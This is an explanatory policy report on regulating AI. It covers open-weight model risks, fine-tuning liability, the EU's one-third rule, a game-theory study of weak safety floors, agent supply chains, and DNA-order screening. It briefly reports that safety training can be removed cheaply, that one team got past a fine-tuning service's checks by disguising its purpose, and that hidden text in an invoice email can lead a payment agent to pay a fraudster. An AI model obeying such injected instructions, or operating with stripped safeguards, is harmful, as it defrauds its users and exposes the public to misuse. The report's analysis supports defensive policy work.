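These figures roughly indicate how long keeping a model closed can protect the public. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. At a lag of six to seven months, an open-weight model equally good at hacking would be expected between early October and early November. It could take longer, because Mythos was probably ahead of the closed models then on sale, but software makers could not count on having more time than that to fix their vulnerabilities.

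The gap may also be shrinking. Mozilla estimates that closed models can currently complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can, but that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. That forecast is weak, though, because the gap reopens whenever the leading developers release new models.

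### Models published abroad

According to Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model soon after the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models. An order to an American company could not prevent Moonshot's release.

Within its own borders, a government can still forbid companies to sell products built on a particular foreign model, make deployers liable for harm, and order hosting sites within its reach to remove the model file. The EU's AI Act covers any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the Act also covers systems whose output people use in the EU, and authorities can ask online services to cut off access to a system.

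These powers work best against companies that have European customers to lose. A developer with no business in the EU can ignore a fine, and someone who has already copied the weights can keep using them in private. Rules on foreign open-weight models therefore mainly affect people who obey the law. They will stop an employer from using a banned model to choose between job applicants, but may well not stop a criminal from using one to write malicious software.

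Banning a country's own developers from publishing model weights has limited effect for a similar reason. By Raschka's figures, an American ban would have removed Ergo but left a Chinese model that was 84 days closer to the frontier than Ergo. A ban would achieve more if the best open-weight model were American, but only until a foreign developer published an equally good one.

### How modification adds risk

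Publishing weights lets many more people modify a model. Many developers of closed models also let customers fine-tune them. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 organisations to 18,000 during 2023, according to Williams and colleagues. Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models when they wrote, and many of these seemed to be altered versions of others.

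Modifying a model can weaken its safeguards. Researchers have removed safety training cheaply while keeping most of a model's abilities. One team did this through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4, getting past the company's checks by disguising its purpose. Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Another team found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes made models more willing to answer dangerous requests. A firm that adapts a chatbot for customer service might never notice this change, because it has no reason to test the chatbot with such requests.

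Modification can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite work by Davidson and colleagues on techniques such as giving a model a web browser, or having it write several answers and pick the best. Davidson and colleagues worked out how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and many to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

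This creates another problem for compute thresholds. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with only a third of the compute that triggers the EU's extra duties. A technique that improves performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would make it perform like a model well above that threshold on the tasks the technique helps with.

Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of a modified model causing harm. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, because news reports about AI misuse seldom identify the underlying model, let alone mention whether anyone had modified it.

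### Who should be responsible for the changes?

One option is to regulate downstream developers, who know what they changed and why. A regulator could then act directly against a firm that sold a dangerous version. But there are many thousands of these developers, a lot of them small, and some have too little access to the underlying model to tell whether they have damaged its safeguards.

Governments could instead make the original developer responsible for limiting dangerous modifications. A developer that runs the model itself can check who its customers are, refuse to fine-tune on weapons data and watch for weakened safeguards. It can also leave a safety margin for improvements that customers are likely to make. This approach would involve only a few companies, but no developer can foresee every change, and one that fears penalties may forbid useful modifications too. A company might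 also set up a subsidiary to do training that the law forbids the parent to do. Nearly all of these measures are impractical for an open-weight model. The developer's best chance to limit the danger is before publication, when it can fine-tune the model as an attacker would and see how dangerous it becomes.

The remaining option is to pass no new rules and rely on liability and voluntary guidance. Courts can deal with harms that legislators did not foresee, but a victim would have to show that a particular modification caused the harm, which is even harder than showing that a particular chatbot did.

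Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for everyone, duties for original developers and, if harms continue, duties for a few downstream developers. The downstream duties would apply only to a developer that modified a model the law already regulated. The developer must also have knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards or had another reason to think the risk had become unacceptable, such as a warning from the original developer. It would then have to register with the regulator and show that its version was safe enough.

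This is a sensible way to deal with a company that removes a model's safeguards and sells the result. It does much less about an anonymous person who removes the safeguards at home, and for biological weapons that person is the greater worry.

### The EU's one-third rule

The EU uses a simpler test. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The company then has to document only the change. If the original posed systemic risk, the company also takes on the extra safety duties. If it can't find out or estimate the original's compute, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

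Ordinary fine-tuning usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so a modifier exceeds the threshold only if it trains the model on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be more than 5.2 trillion tokens.

Hardly any modification comes close to that figure. DeepSeek taught a small model mathematics with 800,000 examples, or perhaps 4 billion tokens, which is less than a thousandth of it. Removing a model's refusals takes much less training, and connecting it to a web browser may take none. Williams and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office expects very few downstream developers to come under the rules.

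The one-third rule spares thousands of small firms from duties designed for large developers. It also makes sense for documentation, because a firm that adds little data has little to describe. But it is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. A company could remove every refusal from a model using far less than a third of the original compute, while one that used half the original compute to improve the model's Finnish would become a provider. Several companies could also modify a model in turn, each staying below a third.

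Williams and colleagues suggest that a compute test for modifiers could start at 10% of the threshold for original developers, or 10^24 operations in the EU. That threshold would also miss nearly all fine-tuning, but their separate test for altered safeguards has no compute minimum.

Developers who modify a model but stay below the EU's threshold must still follow the rules on particular uses, such as hiring and sexual deepfakes. But the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models don't require them to check whether their changes made the model more dangerous.

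### How a weak safety rule can backfire

Regulating only the company that adapts a model might also lead the original developer to do less. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a game between a developer and a specialist, a firm that adapts the developer's model for one market. The game has five steps:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety (a floor) for the developer, the specialist or both.
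2. The two firms agree how to share the revenue. The developer gets a share δ and the specialist gets 1 − δ.
3. The developer builds a model with performance α₀ and safety β₀, or pulls out.
4. The specialist raises these to α₁ and β₁, or pulls out.
5. Customers pay, and the firms divide the revenue.

Each firm's payoff is its share of the revenue minus the cost of its own work:

developer's payoff = δ × revenue(α₁, β₁) − cost of reaching (α₀, β₀)

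specialist's payoff = (1 − δ) × revenue(α₁, β₁) − cost of moving from (α₀, β₀) to (α₁, β₁)

The simplest version leaves out performance:

developer's payoff = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist's payoff = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here *r* is what customers pay for each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety is for each firm. The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last.

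Suppose *r*, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the firms share revenue equally. Without regulation, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever level of safety it receives, because beyond that point extra safety costs more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer contributes 0.25 for the same reason. Final safety is 0.50, and each firm earns 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, which the product already exceeds. The developer then knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 even if it starts from zero. Doing so would cost the specialist 0.49² = 0.240 and bring in 0.245, so it would still make a tiny profit and stay in the market. The developer would also receive 0.245, at no cost, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before. It therefore stops working on safety, and final safety falls to 0.49.

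Without the floor, this strategy would not have paid. The specialist would have added only 0.25, leaving the developer with revenue of 0.125.

A fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but a lower floor can cause a larger one. In this example, any floor on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers final safety, and a floor of 0.38 would cut it by almost a quarter. If the floor is below 0.375, the developer does better by continuing as before, so the rule changes nothing.

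The same formulas give these results for other rules:

| Rule | Developer's safety (β₀) | Final safety (β₁) | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

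Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the safety-only game, some weak floor on the specialist will backfire however the firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. In their version of the 0.49 example, the firms renegotiate the split once they know about the floor. The developer then takes about 88% of the revenue, and final safety is again 0.49.

With suitable safety floors on both firms, safety doubles and both earn a third more than without regulation. They can't easily achieve this by themselves. If the developer voluntarily raised its safety to 0.5, the specialist would earn most by stopping at 0.75 instead of 1. The developer would then earn only 0.125, less than at the start, so it has no reason to go first. Regulation assures each firm that the other will meet its floor. Laufer and colleagues think this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

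A strict floor on the specialist alone also raises final safety to 1 in this example, but the developer takes all the profit. The argument is therefore only against weak rules that apply to specialists alone.

### What the backfire result depends on

The result depends on the specialist being able to replace the developer's safety work. The game treats safety as a single quantity that either firm can supply. In practice, a company that makes software that summarises doctors' notes can check the summaries for errors, but it can't easily find flaws inherited from the model. If the company can't make up for the developer's neglect at an acceptable cost, it will pull out and the developer will earn nothing, so the developer has a reason to keep working on safety.

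For a safety floor to backfire, customers also have to be willing to pay for safety. A hospital may pay more for accurate summaries, but the victim of a deepfake or an epidemic isn't the customer. If revenue didn't depend on safety at all, the firms in the simple game would provide none without regulation, so no floor could make things worse. Backfiring is therefore a bigger concern for medical software than for biological weapons.

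The game also assumes that the regulator enforces the floor perfectly and that each firm can predict the other's response. A real developer has thousands of customers, a reputation to protect and, in the EU and some American states, safety duties of its own, so one weak rule for a single industry probably wouldn't lead it to abandon safety work. But a floor can lower safety even when the developer has several customers. In one of Laufer and colleagues' examples, a floor on three specialists lowered safety in two of their markets and in the three markets combined.

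The effect persists when the game includes performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 versions with both qualities and again found that safety floors for the specialist could backfire when set just below the unregulated level. When they made safety and performance more expensive to improve together and regulated only the specialist, the developer worked on performance and left safety to the specialist.

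Nobody has tested the prediction on real companies. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that the model doesn't measure the effects of any existing law. The model still gives legislators a reason to check how developers respond when a rule covers only the companies that build on their models.

### Agents built from several firms' parts

The game has only two firms, but an AI agent may combine the work of many. Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its invoices. One firm supplies the model, another supplies the software that turns it into an agent, and a third supplies the tool that sends payments. The company gives the agent access to its email and bank account. A fraudster then emails an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to pay a new account, and the agent does so.

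A law might require the company to assess this risk, but the company can't do so alone. The model's developer may know from tests that the model obeys one hidden instruction in 200, and consider that a good result. Only the company can find out how many emails with hidden instructions it receives. If it receives ten a day, it can expect a fraudulent payment about every 20 days, unless another safeguard stops it. Whether one does depends on the agent software and the payment tool, and the people who built those may never have spoken to each other.

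Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, find that regulators in several areas tend to hold the user responsible when an AI agent fails. Yet users often don't know the models' weaknesses, while developers know the weaknesses but not how people will use the models. Some risks arise only when the parts work together, so an agent can fail even if every supplier made a reasonable choice.

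*Regulating AI Agents* identifies a further gap in EU law. A company that makes a tool for agents is usually neither a model provider nor a system provider under the AI Act, so its role depends largely on contracts. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, but companies would not have to use them.

The company with the invoices can still fulfil some duties by itself. It can cap the size of payments, require an employee to approve any new account, and keep the agent away from systems it doesn't need. Reed and colleagues consider such technical limits necessary because reviewing an agent's decisions afterwards is not enough. A law can fairly require these limits of every deployer, but a duty to foresee everything an agent might do would punish companies for things they could not have known.

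### Sharing information, or the model itself

Under the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, if a company changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk, the original provider must give that company technical documents, disclose known limitations and failures, and provide technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

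That exception could defeat the purpose of the sharing duty, because a provider might avoid the duty with one sentence in its terms of use. The Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 are stricter about disclaimers on a related question. Under them, a provider can't keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk category with a bare disclaimer if its other materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. Regulators could read the exception just as narrowly.

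Even a willing supplier may not know what to share. Reed and colleagues note that customers have to know what to ask for, and that suppliers keep much of what they know confidential. A standard list would help suppliers and customers work out what to share and request. It could include safety test results, known failures, and notice of any change to the model. If some details would help an attacker, suppliers could send them to a regulator instead of to customers. *Regulating AI Agents* proposes that the AI Office or another central body pool the information that companies already collect under the Act. That body could then notice failures that no single supplier would see.

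Engler (2022), in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, goes much further and would require any developer that sells a model for high-risk uses, such as hiring or medicine, to give its business customers the model itself. The customers could then test it thoroughly inside their finished products without paying for every query. Regulators could hold these customers fully responsible because they would have everything they needed to examine the model.

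Engler admits that his proposal does nothing to prevent deliberate misuse and probably makes it slightly worse. For the most capable models of 2026, it could make misuse much worse. If 200 companies held copies of a model's weights, and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 87%. Moving all responsibility to the customer could also encourage the behaviour Laufer and colleagues warn about, unless the customer's safety standard was high.

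Customers can get most of the benefit of having a model's weights without receiving them. The developer can let them run large numbers of tests on its own servers at low cost, and keep the version they tested available for as long as their product uses it. A company that makes a hiring tool, for example, mainly needs to see how the tool ranks thousands of applications, which it can do without the weights. A company that assembles an agent from different suppliers' parts also needs each supplier's permission to test them together.

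## Screening DNA orders, and how layers of protection add up

Someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its refusals has got past every safeguard that its developer could switch on or off. But turning a biological design into a weapon still takes physical materials, often including synthetic DNA, which suppliers make to order from a sequence the customer sends as text. A supplier that checks the order can stop it without knowing whether the buyer used a model, or which one.

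The idea of screening DNA orders is older than chatbots. Scientists chemically synthesized poliovirus in 2002, and private efforts to prevent misuse followed, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In 2006, a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the buyer. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) recounts this sale and reports that researchers still regard synthesis as the key point for intercepting misuse, because this is where a digital sequence becomes physical material.

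### What a supplier checks

Screening has four steps:

1. The supplier checks who the customer is, where the DNA is going and whether the customer has a lawful use for it.
2. Software compares the order with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
3. If there is a match, a specialist reviews it. The customer may be a vaccine laboratory, or the sequence may be one that a dangerous microbe shares with harmless relatives.
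4. The supplier ships the order, asks for more evidence, refuses, or reports the customer to the authorities.

The supplier therefore knows both what the customer wants and who the customer is, whereas a chip seller learns only the second.

Benchtop synthesizers complicate screening because they print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, where no supplier sees the sequence. The machine itself has to check each sequence and print only those that pass.

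### Who has to screen

A government can recommend screening, make it a condition of research funding, or require it of every supplier. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares these three approaches, and Britain, the United States and the EU have each chosen a different one.

| Place | Position in early December 2026 | Who can still avoid screening |
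|---|---|---|
| United States | Condition of federal life sciences funding, in full force from October 2027 | Privately funded buyers, and suppliers that serve only them |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 | Any supplier or buyer |
| European Union | Proposed law that would bind all suppliers, with adoption expected in 2027 | Any supplier, unless national law or a customer requires screening |

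The American policy is the newest. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the White House issued the policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in President Trump's executive order. Anyone with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

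The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, will test the screening software, whereas suppliers previously certified themselves. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so a university has a strong reason to monitor what its laboratories buy.

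But the policy doesn't apply to buyers who take no federal money. An estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens is not federally funded, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A supplier with both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, but it doesn't have to. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points to another gap. The rules cover new benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange those older machines but doesn't require it.

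Congress could close the first gap. A Senate bill from January 2026, sponsored by Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would require private suppliers to screen, and the House has its own bill. NTI wants Congress to merge the two into one law that covers every supplier, reseller and machine manufacturer. A law would also be harder for a later president to undo.

Unusually, many of the companies concerned want binding rules. Screening costs money and slows delivery, so a supplier that skips it can undercut one that doesn't. Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, argues for mandatory screening in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. His company would gain from a rule that bound its cheaper rivals, but that doesn't make his argument wrong. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed an open letter in June 2026 calling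 for mandatory screening and record-keeping, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). AI developers have an interest too, since screening by DNA suppliers puts no duty on them.

The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* addresses everyone who sells or uses synthetic DNA in the country, but it is voluntary. Ministers were considering a law by August 2026, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

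The Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders, with penalties of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that health ministers held their first debate on the proposal in June 2026. The EESC (2026), a committee that advises the EU's legislators, wants the EU to go further and license buyers of the most worrying products, much as it already does for drug precursors.

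*Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found screening yields about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. The costs are fairly well known, especially now that free screening software exists. The benefits depend on how likely a biological attack is and how many people it would kill, and nobody knows either figure well. The ratio is therefore better evidence that screening is cheap than that it prevents any particular amount of harm.

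### Suppliers that don't screen

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify. This understates how much of the trade is screened, because the largest suppliers generally screen and some others may do so without saying so. China, for example, has no national requirement, but two of its major suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, belong to an industry consortium whose members commit to screening. Still, a determined buyer may need only one careless supplier.

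American buyers account for 30% to 40% of world purchases. Mehta and Hopkins suggest that American requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders, because foreign suppliers would comply to keep their American customers. Their estimate predates the November policy, which covers only federally funded buyers and so will put less pressure on foreign suppliers than the estimate implies.

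Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. Suppose 80% screen, and 90% of those would catch a particular dangerous order. A buyer who picked a supplier at random would face a 72% chance of detection (0.8 × 0.9), but a buyer who knew which suppliers didn't screen could order from one of them and avoid detection. For this reason, Monrad and colleagues also want wrongdoers to be unsure which suppliers might let an order through. That aim is hard to reconcile with the public's interest in knowing which companies are careless, and with a public list of certified suppliers.

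### How well the check works

Suppliers that do screen can still fail. In one test that Zakaria and colleagues cite, a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them, including 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test. A thorough customer check should have raised doubts about an organisation that didn't exist, so a better list of dangerous sequences would not have fixed all of the problem.

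A supplier also cannot see what a customer has bought elsewhere. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, quoted by Wang, warns that someone could exploit this by spreading purchases across companies. The remedy is to let suppliers or a public body compare suspicious orders, which requires competing companies, sometimes from rival countries, to share customer information.

Screening software looks for resemblance to known threats, but an AI design tool might produce a protein that works like a known toxin without looking much like it. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science*. The programs they tested recognised natural proteins of concern almost perfectly but did much worse on AI-designed versions, and one flagged only 23% of them. After an update, the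 programs flagged an average of 72% of all the AI-designed versions and 97% of those most likely to work.

The 23% and 72% aren't directly comparable as before and after, because the first is the worst program's score and the second is an average. The remaining 3% is probably the most important figure. Nobody made the proteins, so "most likely to work" is a computer's prediction, and some that got through might have been harmless. The episode went about as well as it could have, because researchers found the weakness and software makers repaired it before anyone is known to have exploited it. But each new generation of design tools may require another repair.

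Developers of design tools could help screeners by watermarking the tools' output. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a prototype watermark that Google DeepMind has built for AI-generated proteins. It is meant to survive in the design without spoiling the protein's function, and would let a DNA supplier tell that a sequence came from a particular tool. Unlike ordinary screening, this works only if the buyer used a model that adds watermarks. A wrongdoer would choose one that doesn't, so a supplier couldn't conclude anything from a missing watermark.

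Gronvall also points out that synthetic DNA is not the only way to obtain or alter a pathogen. Screening restricts one route to a biological weapon but leaves others open, though some of those demand more skill or access.

### Strengthening society's defences

DNA screening is one of a group of measures meant to limit what people can do with dangerous AI, on the assumption that some will have it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that governments can't rely only on controlling which models exist and who has them, because training keeps getting cheaper.

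They sort the alternatives by when each one acts. A society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it once someone attempts it, or remedy the damage. In the biological case, a criminal penalty helps to avoid the use, a DNA supplier defends against it by refusing an order, and a vaccine is a remedy. The same scheme fits other harms, such as cyberattacks. A hospital can install security fixes before an attack, isolate infected machines during it, and restore its records from a backup afterwards. None of these measures requires anyone to know whether the attacker used AI.

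In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. If so, there may be time to prepare for many harms. This reasoning is least reassuring about attackers, because a small group planning an attack can use a new tool without committee approval, whereas a hospital needs years to reorganise its work around one.

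Preparation has been slow. The US government first published voluntary guidance on DNA screening in 2010, and its funding conditions won't apply in full until October 2027, whereas open-weight models follow closed ones within months. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) describes American biosecurity as structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat. For example, customs officers can seize suspicious biological material at the border but have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to Atanda's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (2026).

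Another argument for these measures is that they are useful even if no attack comes. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness because they would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. A rule on AI models would not bring this kind of benefit if the feared misuse never happened.

### When an attack outpaces the defence

Some attacks may do most of their damage before a remedy is ready. Suppose doctors identify a new disease when 100 people have it, and the total doubles every week. CEPI, an international vaccine funder, aims to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. By day 100, about 2 million people would have caught the disease, and most of the world would still be waiting for a dose. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised nearly a year after the virus's genome was published.

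Finding the outbreak earlier or slowing its spread could greatly reduce the number of infections. If officials found it two weeks sooner, at 25 cases, and used the time to start on a vaccine, about 500,000 people would have been infected when the vaccine arrived. If isolation, masks and better ventilation stretched the doubling time to two weeks, the total after 100 days would be about 14,000. The objection is therefore strong against a plan that relies on vaccines alone, but much weaker if the plan also slows the spread.

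AI may also help defenders. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI's use in biological defence deserves at least as much attention as the threat. The gains will depend on which step AI speeds up. Designing the Covid-19 vaccines was already quick, so faster design would have saved little time. Faster trials and manufacturing would have saved much more, but these are harder to do on a computer.

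Strong defences might also discourage an attack. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) combines prevention with detection, response and attribution (working out who was responsible). A government is less likely to release a pathogen if the attack will probably fail and investigators will probably trace it. Like criminal penalties, this does less to deter attackers who expect to die.

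### How three layers combine

Protection against a biological weapon depends on several layers because no single one is close to perfect. These include an AI company's safeguards, a supplier's DNA screening, and officials' efforts to discover the plot or contain the outbreak. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer misses 10% of attempts, since nobody has measured the real rates.

If the layers fail independently, an attempt that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the next. All three then miss

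0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1% of attempts.

Now suppose a tenth of each layer's misses have one shared cause that defeats all three layers at once. That cause accounts for a tenth of 10%, or 1% of all attempts. Each layer also misses roughly another 9% for reasons of its own. The total is about

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09³ = 0.01 + 0.0007, or 1.07% of attempts.

This small overlap makes failure almost 11 times as likely, and the shared cause causes 93% of the failures. Engineers who assess nuclear plant safety use a similar calculation because one flood can disable both a pump and its backup.

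The same method shows which improvements would help most:

| Arrangement | Attempts that every layer misses |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.10% |
| Three layers with a tenth of misses shared | 1.07% |
| The same, plus a fourth layer with the same shared weakness | 1.01% |
| The same, plus a fourth layer without the shared weakness | 0.11% |
| Three layers, each missing half as many attempts, with a tenth of misses still shared | 0.51% |

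A fourth layer of protection removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk if it fails for different reasons than the other three, but almost none if whatever defeats them also defeats it.

If an attacker has removed the safeguards from an open-weight model, the AI company's layer misses everything and only two layers remain. Together they miss 1% of attempts if they fail independently, and about 1.8% with the shared cause. Attackers also look for routes that avoid the checks, rather than picking methods at random as the calculation assumes, so a layer's average record overstates how well it works against a careful attacker.

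### What could defeat several layers at once

A single AI advance might weaken several layers of protection at once. A much better design tool could have abilities that a developer's tests weren't built to find, produce sequences that screening software doesn't recognise, and help a pathogen evade existing vaccines.

Developers who filter training data, companies that build classifiers and suppliers who screen DNA may all start from the same list of known dangers. A threat missing from that list would then get past all of them. NIST's new duty to maintain a single American list of sequences of concern makes this more likely, although it will also raise standards at the worst suppliers. Testing the screeners against threats that aren't on the list would reduce the risk.

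Several layers can also fail because of one person. A scientist with a real post at a respected institute could qualify for restricted AI tools, controlled pathogen data and DNA that a supplier would refuse to send to a stranger, because each check would rely on the same credentials. Funding could be another shared cause of failure, since both NIST's screening work and the federal centre that tests AI models depend on the Commerce Department's budget. Zakaria and colleagues add that in a country with weak rules, the customer check, the sequence check and the export controls may all be missing.

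DNA screening therefore works best alongside a defence that doesn't depend on anyone recognising the sequence or suspecting the buyer. Cleaner indoor air slows the spread of any airborne infection, including one that is new to every AI model, supplier and inspector.
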